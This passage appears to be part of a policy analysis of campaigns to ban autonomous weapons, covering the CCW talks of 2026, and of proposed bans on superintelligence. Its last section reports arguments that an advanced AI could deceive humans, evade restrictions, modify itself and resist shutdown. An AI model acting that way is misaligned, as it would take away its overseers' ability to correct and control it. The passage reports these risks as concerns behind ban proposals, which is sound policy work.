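| Visibility | Few people have seen one, but everyone knows the mushroom cloud | Easy to photograph | Often identical to a remotely controlled weapon |
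| Known victims | Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests | Thousands of people a year, many of whom lose limbs | Hard to tell apart from the victims of other weapons |
| Military value | Owners think nothing can replace it | Fairly low by the 1990s | High |
| Civilian uses of the technology | Nuclear power and medicine | Almost none | Self-driving cars, robots and much else |
| Verification | Inspectors can count missiles and track nuclear material | Inspectors can count stocks and search the ground | Outsiders cannot see how much the weapon does by itself |

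Autonomous weapons resemble nuclear weapons most in their military value. *Stepping back from the brink* (Frank Sauer, 2021; not the co-author of Sauer and Reveraert) describes blinding lasers as an exotic niche and landmines as partly replaceable. Autonomy promises a much larger advantage, because a weapon that needs no radio link is harder to jam, one operator can direct dozens of weapons, and the machine reacts faster than a person could.

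Autonomous weapons, like nuclear weapons, also risk accidental escalation. Sauer describes a RAND Corporation war game in which players set their forces to full autonomy to show resolve. In one case, the machines used force that the humans had not intended, in a situation nobody had anticipated. Rivals therefore have some interest in shared limits, as they do with nuclear weapons.

A nuclear weapon needs rare material and large facilities, and only nine states have built and kept one. Autonomy consists mainly of software, which anyone who has it can easily copy, and companies and universities do most of the innovating. The campaign against nuclear weapons could build on a taboo, since nobody has used one in war since 1945, whereas armies already use weapons with some autonomy every day.

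### The blinding laser protocol

Campaigners' favorite precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because in it the major powers agreed to ban a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is an insider's account from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts, partly to answer the objection that it is better to be blinded than killed. As late as January 1995, the United States opposed any protocol on the subject.

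Events that year made the weapons seem real. A Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometer away. Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programs in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary in July. On September 1 the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently and support negotiations. The CCW adopted the protocol by consensus on October 13.

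The protocol on blinding laser weapons prohibits the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind the unaided eye permanently, even if they have other combat functions. It does not cover accidental blinding by lasers used to measure distance, guide missiles or attack optical equipment. It also does not prohibit production. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate.

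The ban on blinding lasers succeeded largely because militaries gave up so little. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). The ban was also narrow enough that armies could keep the lasers they valued. Michael Matheson, who led the American delegation, later told a UN webinar that this narrow scope had persuaded some reluctant states, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2022).

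The injury caused by blinding lasers was also easy to imagine. The cover of the Red Cross's brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The Red Cross also warned that the lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so an army that adopted them could expect its own soldiers to face them before long.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, presented the protocol banning blinding lasers as a model for banning killer robots. It argued that the protocol had not held back laser eye surgery or laser-guided weapons, so a ban on autonomous weapons need not hold back self-driving cars. It also suggested that stigma may have helped keep even states outside the protocol from producing or using blinding lasers.

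The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof disagreed a few weeks later. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) combines two historical studies into a list of twelve traits that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. It helps, for instance, if the weapon is ineffective, if armies have alternatives, if no army has adopted it yet and if outsiders can identify violations. Crootof found that only one of the twelve, an active campaign, favored a ban on autonomous weapons. She thought these weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which past bans had failed to stop.

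Crootof has the stronger argument about banning the whole class. The protocol on blinding lasers is also weak evidence about stigma, because the likeliest holdouts agreed to the ban before the stigma existed. The Pentagon canceled its laser rifle the month the protocol was adopted, and there were signs that China's Norinco had withdrawn its laser weapon. Both decisions fit the theory that a norm can restrain powerful states, but neither country gave up a weapon it thought it needed.

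### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) is the fullest study of how the campaign differs from its predecessors, and compares it with the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. Rosert and Sauer are sympathetic critics, and Sauer belongs to a group of scientists and scholars that co-founded Stop Killer Robots. They divide a campaign's strategy into three components, concerning the issue, the actors and the institution.

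Rosert and Sauer think a campaign's message should be simple, concrete and emotional, and should connect the weapon to something people already reject. The campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines could say that blinding is cruel or that mines maim civilians. "Killer robots" is just as catchy, but it sounds like science fiction, which helps opponents dismiss talks on autonomous weapons as premature.

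The deeper difficulty, which the campaign now acknowledges, is that autonomy is a function, not a kind of weapon, and can vary from one task or moment to the next. Stigma depends on a clear line between what is disgraceful and what is acceptable, and Rosert and Sauer doubt that anyone can draw one for autonomous weapons as a category. They also point out that, unlike mines and blinding lasers, these weapons cause no characteristic injury.

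The actor component covers whom campaigners recruit and how they pressure governments. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross matter especially because other groups tend to take up causes these two adopt. The landmine campaign published lists that praised some governments and shamed others, while the Red Cross worked against lasers mainly by supplying expertise. Rosert and Sauer found that Stop Killer Robots was doing well on this component and suggested no major changes.

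The institution component is the choice of forum. The laser ban was negotiated in the CCW, while the landmine campaign left it. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign against autonomous weapons was too weak to leave, because only 30 states supported a ban and no government was leading the effort as Canada had on landmines. They advised campaigners to stay and challenge the CCW's custom of deciding by consensus, since it could in theory decide by majority vote.

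This part of the analysis is out of date, because Austria has since taken the lead and more than 120 states want a treaty. But the problem of definition is as serious as it was in 2020.

They mainly advise campaigners to stop seeking a ban on a category of weapons and instead ask states to write into the laws of war a general duty to keep meaningful human control over weapons. Diplomats would then not need to agree on which weapons count as autonomous. The campaign had already moved in this direction with the treaty elements it adopted in 2019.

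### Accuracy and human dignity

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer warned campaigners against relying on their usual opening argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. This argument worked against landmines, which will never be able to make that distinction. But software can improve, and a weapon opposed only for hitting the wrong people becomes acceptable once it can avoid them.

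When campaigners argue that autonomous weapons endanger civilians, supporters of the weapons reply that machines do not panic or seek revenge, and could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The campaigners' argument could also lead governments to settle for minor restrictions, such as allowing the weapons only at sea or in other places with few civilians, and it implies that there is nothing wrong with letting a machine kill soldiers.

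Rosert and Sauer would rather put human dignity first. Like the campaign's objection to digital dehumanization, this argument holds even if the machine makes no mistakes. An algorithm has no conception of what it means to take a life, and soldiers have as much dignity as civilians. Sauer cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state may not use the passengers as mere instruments, even to save people on the ground.

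Critics reply that dignity is too vague a concept. Rosert and Sauer answer that the laws of war rely on other vague concepts, such as proportionality. Critics also object that the victim is equally dead whether a person or a machine made the decision. Rosert and Sauer reply that people who kill should at least have to carry the decision on their conscience, and that a society that leaves such decisions to machines may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms.

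That reply is less convincing. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates knows nothing about the people it kills, yet few people think artillery violates human dignity in the same way. Rosert and Sauer could say that the crew at least decided to fire, but a commander also decides to launch an autonomous weapon. The two cases differ in how much the person knew about the target and how long before the strike they decided. These are differences of degree, so drawing a line is also a problem for the argument from dignity.

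The moral argument against autonomous weapons may still be the better one for a campaign. In surveys for Stop Killer Robots, 61 percent of people across the countries polled opposed the weapons in 2018. Opposition was 52 percent in the United States, 59 percent in China and 60 percent in Russia. Opponents' main reason was that the weapons cross a moral line. But the campaign commissioned these surveys, and they predate the large-scale use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine.

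### Three hard cases

Sauer breaks an attack into steps, including finding a target, tracking it, selecting it and using force against it. A weapon is autonomous if it completes every step without human intervention, though selecting the target and using force matter most. This definition is clearer than one that depends on defining a robot, but it classifies some weapons in surprising ways.

Missile defense systems such as Phalanx and Patriot can fire without human input, so they count as autonomous. Some governments tried to keep them out of the discussion by calling them "automatic", but Sauer says engineers see no clear boundary between the two terms. He thinks the target matters more than the label. A frigate that lets its computer fire at incoming missiles for a short time on the open sea, to protect its crew, can still be under human control. If piloted aircraft joined the attack,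 he thinks endangering the pilots could be acceptable in desperate self-defense. This exception is sensible for one ship, but a country fighting off an invasion could claim it for much of the war.

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy searches for radar signals and attacks their source by itself, so it is clearly autonomous. Suppose instead that a pilot selects a tank, jamming cuts the radio link, and software steers the munition the rest of the way. Because a person selected the target, this is closer to an ordinary guided missile. But if the tank disappears behind trees and the software switches to a truck, the software has selected the target. The munition would then have become an autonomous weapon in its last few seconds of flight, without anyone on the ground being able to tell.

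A system that suggests targets for a person to approve is not autonomous, even if the person has only a few seconds to decide. But people tend to trust machines uncritically, which Sauer calls automation bias, and someone in a hurry may approve nearly everything. In 2019 the head of the US Air Force presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship in which machines relayed the target from a satellite through other systems to a destroyer. The only human decision was the last one, whether the destroyer should fire. Sauer would require a person who understands the situation to trigger every shot from an AI-assisted tank gun in a city.

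The category therefore includes missile defenses, which worry few people, but excludes systems whose targets a person hurriedly approves, even though that human control may be little more than a formality. Stigmatizing the whole category would discredit some systems that save lives and leave out some of the most troubling ones.

### Autonomy on the battlefield in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has brought partial autonomy into everyday use, mainly because of jamming. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot who said his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometers away without AI guidance. Trench Art, a military newsletter, reports that short-range drones got AI targeting on a large scale first, in 2025, and that longer-range ones followed in 2026.

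Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions at targets inside Russia in about three months, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, a defense source told Janes (2026). The Hornet has a range of over 200 kilometers and can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. Other Ukrainian drones intercept attack drones, and Varenikova (2026) reported in June that they had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November.

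CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically still depend on people for at least part of finding, selecting and attacking targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard described this as "task-level autonomy", short of a full killer robot. But Ukraine is fitting ground robots with AI that helps them identify enemy soldiers from farther away, according to The Strategist, an Australian defense website.

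There is little sign that anyone is ashamed of autonomous weapons. A Ukrainian ministry has openly described how its long-range drones switch to autonomous control for the final approach and recognize military equipment (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). The Hornet appeared in a demonstration at a US military exercise in California in July 2026. Governments usually advertise weapons that bring them prestige, and under the tests for stigma set out earlier, such pride counts against the idea that autonomous weapons have been stigmatized.

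But Ukraine is defending itself, and these accounts are mostly about strikes on drones and equipment. Its officials might be less open about a weapon that selected people to kill.

### Prohibiting a function without banning a machine

The campaign's best reply to the problem of definition is that governments can prohibit what a machine does without prohibiting the machine. Human Rights Watch (2020) proposed such a ban, on weapons that operate without meaningful human control. The laser protocol similarly banned only lasers designed for one purpose. A practice can also be stigmatized even if it isn't tied to a particular object. Torture needs no special equipment, but governments that use it nearly always deny it.

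Campaigners also reject the idea that the technology is too new for a treaty. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School clinic accepted that no existing agreement is a complete model, but argued that drafters could adapt elements from existing law and from principles on AI. In 2015, Human Rights Watch had even argued that a ban was more urgent because autonomous weapons could revolutionize war. Crootof pointed out that this explains why people might want a ban but not why states would agree to one. She thought states that would not ban the weapons might still regulate them, and suggested a framework treaty with separate agreements on matters such as accountability.

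A rule about human control can work as law even if it is a poor basis for stigma. Sauer says that no single standard of control fits every situation, and a frigate and a tank gun need different ones. Rosert and Sauer's proposal therefore lacks the clear line that they say stigma requires. Autonomous weapons also differ from torture, because torture survivors can describe what someone did to them, while survivors of a drone strike may not know whether a person or a computer chose the target.

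Stop Killer Robots now wants to prohibit machines from selecting people as targets, which would give the public a clearer line. This prohibition would still allow missile defenses, and it would fit the argument from dignity. But a drone that hunts for trucks also kills drivers, and its users can say that it targets only vehicles. A government that used software to pick out soldiers could claim that an operator had approved each strike, and outsiders could rarely prove otherwise.

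## Negotiating with the main developers or without them

Supporters of the nuclear ban got their treaty by leaving the forums where nuclear-armed states could block it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have so far stayed in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the 128 member states can block a decision. In November 2026 the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, so supporters must now decide whether to spend two more years there or start negotiating without the United States and Russia.

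### Three places to negotiate

The choice of forum is largely a trade between participation and strength. A text that needs everyone's agreement can be no stronger than the most reluctant government will accept, while a two-thirds vote allows a much stronger text but may lead the countries it would constrain most to stay away. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) compares the CCW with the two main alternatives, a process that the UN General Assembly sets up and a stand-alone treaty that a group of governments organizes.

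| | CCW | General Assembly process | Stand-alone treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can negotiate | The 128 members | All UN members | Governments that endorse the aim beforehand; others can observe |
| Rule for decisions on substance | Consensus | Two-thirds majority | Two-thirds majority |
| Campaign groups | Can speak, though Russia and India have tried to stop them | Could not attend the closed talks on the nuclear ban | Had nearly the same role as governments, but no vote |
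| Example | Blinding laser protocol | Nuclear ban treaty | Landmine and cluster munition treaties |

Human Rights Watch quotes an Austrian ambassador as saying that "high unity of purpose" was one of the main reasons the nuclear ban talks finished so quickly. That unity was easier to reach because most opponents had stayed away.

A state that takes part in negotiations may still not join the treaty. The United States took part in the landmine negotiations and asked for a geographic exception, among other changes. The other governments refused, and it did not sign.

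### The talks before November 2026

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. At their review conference in December 2021, most wanted a binding agreement, but Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed one. The conference told a group of government experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". When the experts met in March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days.

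Votes in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, showed how few governments objected. On November 6, 2025, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed an Austrian resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution asked the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). On October 29, 2026, the committee went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

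These numbers overstate the support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and about a dozen opposed. Both resolutions also left the matter with the CCW. Stop Killer Robots complained that the 2025 text did not even renew the informal consultations that 96 states had attended that May.

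Support grew inside the CCW too. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. The number passed 70 during a week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. The chair of the talks, In den Bosch, told Al-Monitor (2026) that the UN Secretary-General's end-of-2026 deadline for agreeing a treaty would realistically be missed. He also warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW could not agree.

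In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a strict timetable under which experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). On October 22, fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called for a strict mandate (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks*, 2026, summarizing reporting by *The Guardian*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee handling the issue, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028.

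### The Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold is not neutral, because he works for Lex International, a group founded by ICAN's former director Beatrice Fihn that wants a treaty, but other reports agree with him on the outcome.

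A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the draft included weaker alternatives to its main terms, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday night, supporters of a treaty made one concession after another. They agreed to replace the "protocol" with an instrument that had binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption of a protocol", and then to drop the presumption. At about two in the morning the text still mentioned negotiating and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by half past three. The conference approved the remaining text just before five.

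Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Delegates heard informally that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any "negotiations". The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia was filibustering while American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. But Løvold thinks both countries got what they wanted, because the United States could stay polite as long as Russia kept objecting.

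China said it supported a new protocol or was willing to consider one. This is encouraging, but China risked little by saying so, since Russia is sure to block negotiations. The United States said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week, which suggests that the United States would rather deal directly with China than accept a treaty.

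Bot Mutiny gives conflicting accounts of the Europeans' position. It lists European and NATO states, including Ukraine, among those open to a protocol, but also lists Britain, France and Germany among those that resisted a binding law and advocated a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had called for a strict negotiating mandate only a month earlier. They may have retreated when it became clear that Russia would not change its position, or they may have wanted negotiations without committing to the result.

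### What the two-year mandate says

Under the new mandate, the government experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. That is the main question, and any member can block a decision on it.

The mandate does not mention prohibitions either, but Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told AFP that the process should establish which weapons international law can forbid and which it can regulate (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)).

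In 2021, the experts' instructions were already to "elaborate" possible measures "by consensus". Five years later, "possible measures" have become "an instrument", and there is a deadline for producing it. That is some progress, because the experts now have to work on a single agreement instead of exchanging proposals, but it is much less than most governments wanted.

Switzerland called the result a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed it but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Fihn said that governments were putting the problem off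 for two more years.

Løvold reported that before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that left the outcome open, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources". Each of the treaty's supporters also had a veto and could have blocked the new mandate, but none did. On the last day, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "We cannot leave the table with empty hands", as The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported. Governments that want an agreement have more to lose from a collapse than governments that are happy without one, so giving every government a veto mostly helps the second group.

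### The case for leaving

Human Rights Watch made a similar point in 2022, arguing that powerful states can usually block a proposal without hesitation, while weaker ones worry about alienating important allies. It also argued that the possibility of a vote changes how governments negotiate, even if nobody calls one. The landmine and cluster munition talks never needed a vote, but governments that knew they could lose one had a reason to compromise.

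Leaving the CCW would also allow supporters to set a deadline. The landmine, cluster munition and nuclear treaties each took seven to fifteen months from launch to adoption, whereas the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who wrote the 2022 report, told *The Guardian* that fifteen months would be enough for an autonomous weapons treaty too. The United States had proposed taking five years.

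Some governments worry that a treaty from outside the UN would lack legitimacy. Human Rights Watch replied that the landmine treaty, which was negotiated outside the UN, had 164 members at the time, while the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had 126. Diplomats had also said privately that leaving the CCW might look like bad faith after they had spent years asking it to act. Human Rights Watch noted that CCW members had called the convention "an appropriate framework" for the issue in 2019, which does not make it the only one. Work there could continue alongside other negotiations.

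The political scientist Charli Carpenter thought that even failed talks in the CCW were useful. Her World Politics Review column *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, written after the 2021 conference, argues that campaigners go to the CCW mainly to recruit friendly governments, and only secondarily to persuade those blocking a treaty. Diplomats who work on inhumane weapons gather there, and campaigners get to know them in meetings and hallways. When the talks fail, other governments become more determined, and the failure stigmatizes those who caused it. Carpenter cites research by Margarita Petrova that treats this stigma as a key step in building a norm.

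The first half of this argument has held up fairly well. Campaigners counted more than 70 states that wanted a treaty in 2022 and 130 in 2026, although the two counts may not use the same standard. There is much less evidence of stigma. Russia obstructed the talks in 2022 and again in 2026. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution in 2023 but against the one in 2026. The later resolution asked for more, but a government ashamed of blocking a treaty would probably have abstained instead of voting with North Korea and Belarus.

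When talks are blocked, the blame also falls unevenly. Russia, already under sanctions for invading Ukraine, drew most of the criticism in Geneva. Quieter opponents, which might have cared more about their reputations, got the same weak mandate with less of the blame. A vote on the treaty itself would make each of them take a public position, which is a better reason to leave the talks than the stigma of blocking them.

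Carpenter predicted that governments would meet about a treaty again within five years, but outside Geneva. They did meet, but in Geneva. She also said that a separate process needed a government with enough commitment and money to host it, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Austria is the obvious candidate, but it has kept asking the CCW to act, in its 2025 resolution and in the seven-country proposal.

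### The case for staying

A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel could bind mainly countries that had no advanced autonomous weapons. Its rules might be excellent but have no effect on the armies most likely to break them. A weaker rule that those armies followed could save more lives.

The CCW has occasionally produced such a rule. The major powers agreed to its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, but the Pentagon had no need for those weapons. The CCW's newest protocol, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded weapons after a war.

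Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns that a "ban or bust" attitude can hide points on which governments already agree. The warning has some merit, since in September 2026 the experts, who include Americans and Russians, agreed by consensus on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. Løvold calls their report heavily watered-down, but it gives negotiators a starting text, which they could also use in another forum.

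Supporters of leaving can reply that a country that takes part in negotiations will not necessarily accept the result. Even a binding CCW protocol applies only to members that choose to join it. In 2022 the existing protocols each had between 96 and 119 members, out of 126 countries in the convention. Russia could spend two years weakening an agreement and then decline to join it.

The CCW is also less inclusive than its defenders suggest. About a third of the world's countries do not belong to it. On the last day of the November conference, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair because several nonmembers could not take part in the negotiations. All of those nonmembers could vote in a General Assembly process.

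Waiting is also harmful, because armies are adopting these weapons while diplomats talk. But a weak agreement could do harm too. Human Rights Watch warned that voluntary guidelines would legitimize autonomous weapons as long as armies followed the guidelines. For anyone who hopes to stigmatize the weapons, a text that everyone approves and that calls them acceptable may be worse than no text.

The strongest reason to stay in the CCW for now is that the new mandate has an end date. If the experts produce nothing binding by 2028, hesitant governments will find it harder to argue that the CCW needs more time. But those governments could have concluded in 2021 that more time wouldn't help, and supporters who mean to leave in 2028 would need to find a host and money for talks elsewhere well before then.

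### What NATO members change

Human Rights Watch names six countries as the core group behind the nuclear ban: Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. The first four were also among the seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in October 2026. Of the other three, New Zealand and Panama have joined the nuclear treaty, but Belgium, a NATO member, has not.

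Nearly all NATO members stayed away from the nuclear ban talks, as the United States did, but several have openly disagreed with it on autonomous weapons. This is easier because no alliance commitment depends on autonomous weapons the way NATO's nuclear strategy depends on American bombs.

Support from countries such as France and Ukraine partly answers the objection that a treaty would bind only countries with nothing to give up. France has a large arms industry, and Ukraine uses weapons with partial autonomy every day. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, both could be critical states, as France and Britain were for landmines. Stop Killer Robots answered the objection in the same way when it described an earlier group of governments that wanted negotiations, some of which had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

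But NATO members have so far supported negotiations inside the CCW, where the United States has a veto, and may be less willing to join a process that the United States boycotts. Those near Russia also want to keep their military options open, and five of them have just left the landmine treaty for that reason. If NATO members did take part, they would probably want looser rules than Austria or Mexico. Supporters of a treaty would then again have to weigh wider participation against stronger rules, this time with France and Germany instead of Russia and the United States.

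Public opinion might help. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 percent of British respondents supported an international agreement to control AI weapons, as did similar shares in France and Germany. The British government still did not back the call for a strict mandate. Respondents who want a treaty may not care whether their government negotiates it without the United States.

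If Austria or Ireland called a conference outside the CCW, governments could no longer support a treaty while relying on Russia to block it. Some of the 130 would probably drop out. The number remaining would be the first reliable count of countries prepared to go ahead without the main developers. The treaty's value would depend heavily on whether Belgium, France, Germany and Ukraine were among them.

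## What a prohibition on superintelligence would stigmatize

The campaigns against superintelligence have a public statement, proposals for a treaty, and bills in the United States and Britain, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), but they have no equivalent of the Geneva talks to stay in or leave. Some of these measures would ban superintelligence itself, while others would ban the largest training runs or the research that might lead to superintelligence. People who learned to condemn one of these things might not care about another.

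### What the campaigns ask for

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill on data centers from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this demand. The demand does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how to measure public support.

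The nonprofit ControlAI wants national bans on superintelligence, followed by a treaty. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), calls on the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an agreement. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, proposes the same order for Britain in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defense think tank RUSI. PauseAI's proposed treaty would apply earlier in AI development, because it would halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems whether or not they were close to superintelligence.

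The most detailed proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress on September 23, 2026. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had also included systems that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks.

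The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits. A system with even one would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, including inside the company that made it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them name five, which are the capacity to:

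- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Finally, the bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

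| Proposal | What it would forbid | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it |
| ControlAI | Developing superintelligence | Miotti gives no end date |
| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general-purpose systems | Until developers know how to make them safe |
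| The Act's ban | Superintelligence, and any system with a precursor trait | Permanently, in the case of superintelligence |
| The Act's pause | Work on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations | Until the new department is running and has set rules |

### Shame, self-interest and enforcement

ICAN openly sought to stigmatize nuclear weapons. Miotti, Browne and the bill's sponsors do not argue for stigmatizing superintelligence, and none cites the ban treaty as a model. Miotti cites deterrence and nonproliferation as precedents, writing that people called nonproliferation unrealistic too, yet no country has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. That record is a poor argument for any particular treaty. Browne attributes it partly to luck, and the taboo on use and the fear of retaliation must also have helped.

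Sanders and Casar come closest to relabeling superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction. They compare their proposed penalties, up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies, to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The threat of prison can deter people whether or not they feel ashamed of the work. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* described the aim as making superintelligence "as radioactive as enriched uranium", but that was the reporter's phrase.

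Miotti and Browne appeal mainly to self-interest. Both argue that no state would benefit if anyone, including itself, built a technology that nobody could control. A government that believed this would not need shaming, so the argument could persuade even governments that ignore moral criticism. It fails with a government that thinks its own companies could control the technology, because that government has a strong reason to build it first. In September 2026, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported, though he was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

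Miotti would back the prohibition with export controls and sanctions. Reputation matters more where enforcement is weak. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines NATO's members and China agreeing to cap the computing power used to train AI, without any way to switch off each other's chips. Finke thinks a great power's main reason to comply would then be the reputational damage from cheating. But only states that have joined an agreement can cheat on it, and ICAN's theory requires a treaty to put pressure on states that never join.

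### No victims yet

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so campaigners have no photographs of one and no testimony from victims. The campaign against blinding lasers had the same problem, but the Red Cross could show soldiers blinded by gas, and anyone can imagine losing their sight. Human extinction would leave no survivors to testify, and it is harder to imagine than blindness.

The case therefore rests on predictions by experts. Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne says that today's leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance and warn that they see no way to control AI more intelligent than people. Such a warning can persuade the public that a technology is dangerous, but it may not persuade them that the people building it are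 disgraceful, particularly when some of those people have given the same warning.

People first disapproved of using nuclear weapons, and the ban treaty is meant to extend that disapproval to owning them. A norm against superintelligence could not develop in the same order. Browne points out that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, and argues that a superintelligence could do all three. If so, the dangerous act is building it, and stigma would have to attach to development from the start, when outsiders can see the least.

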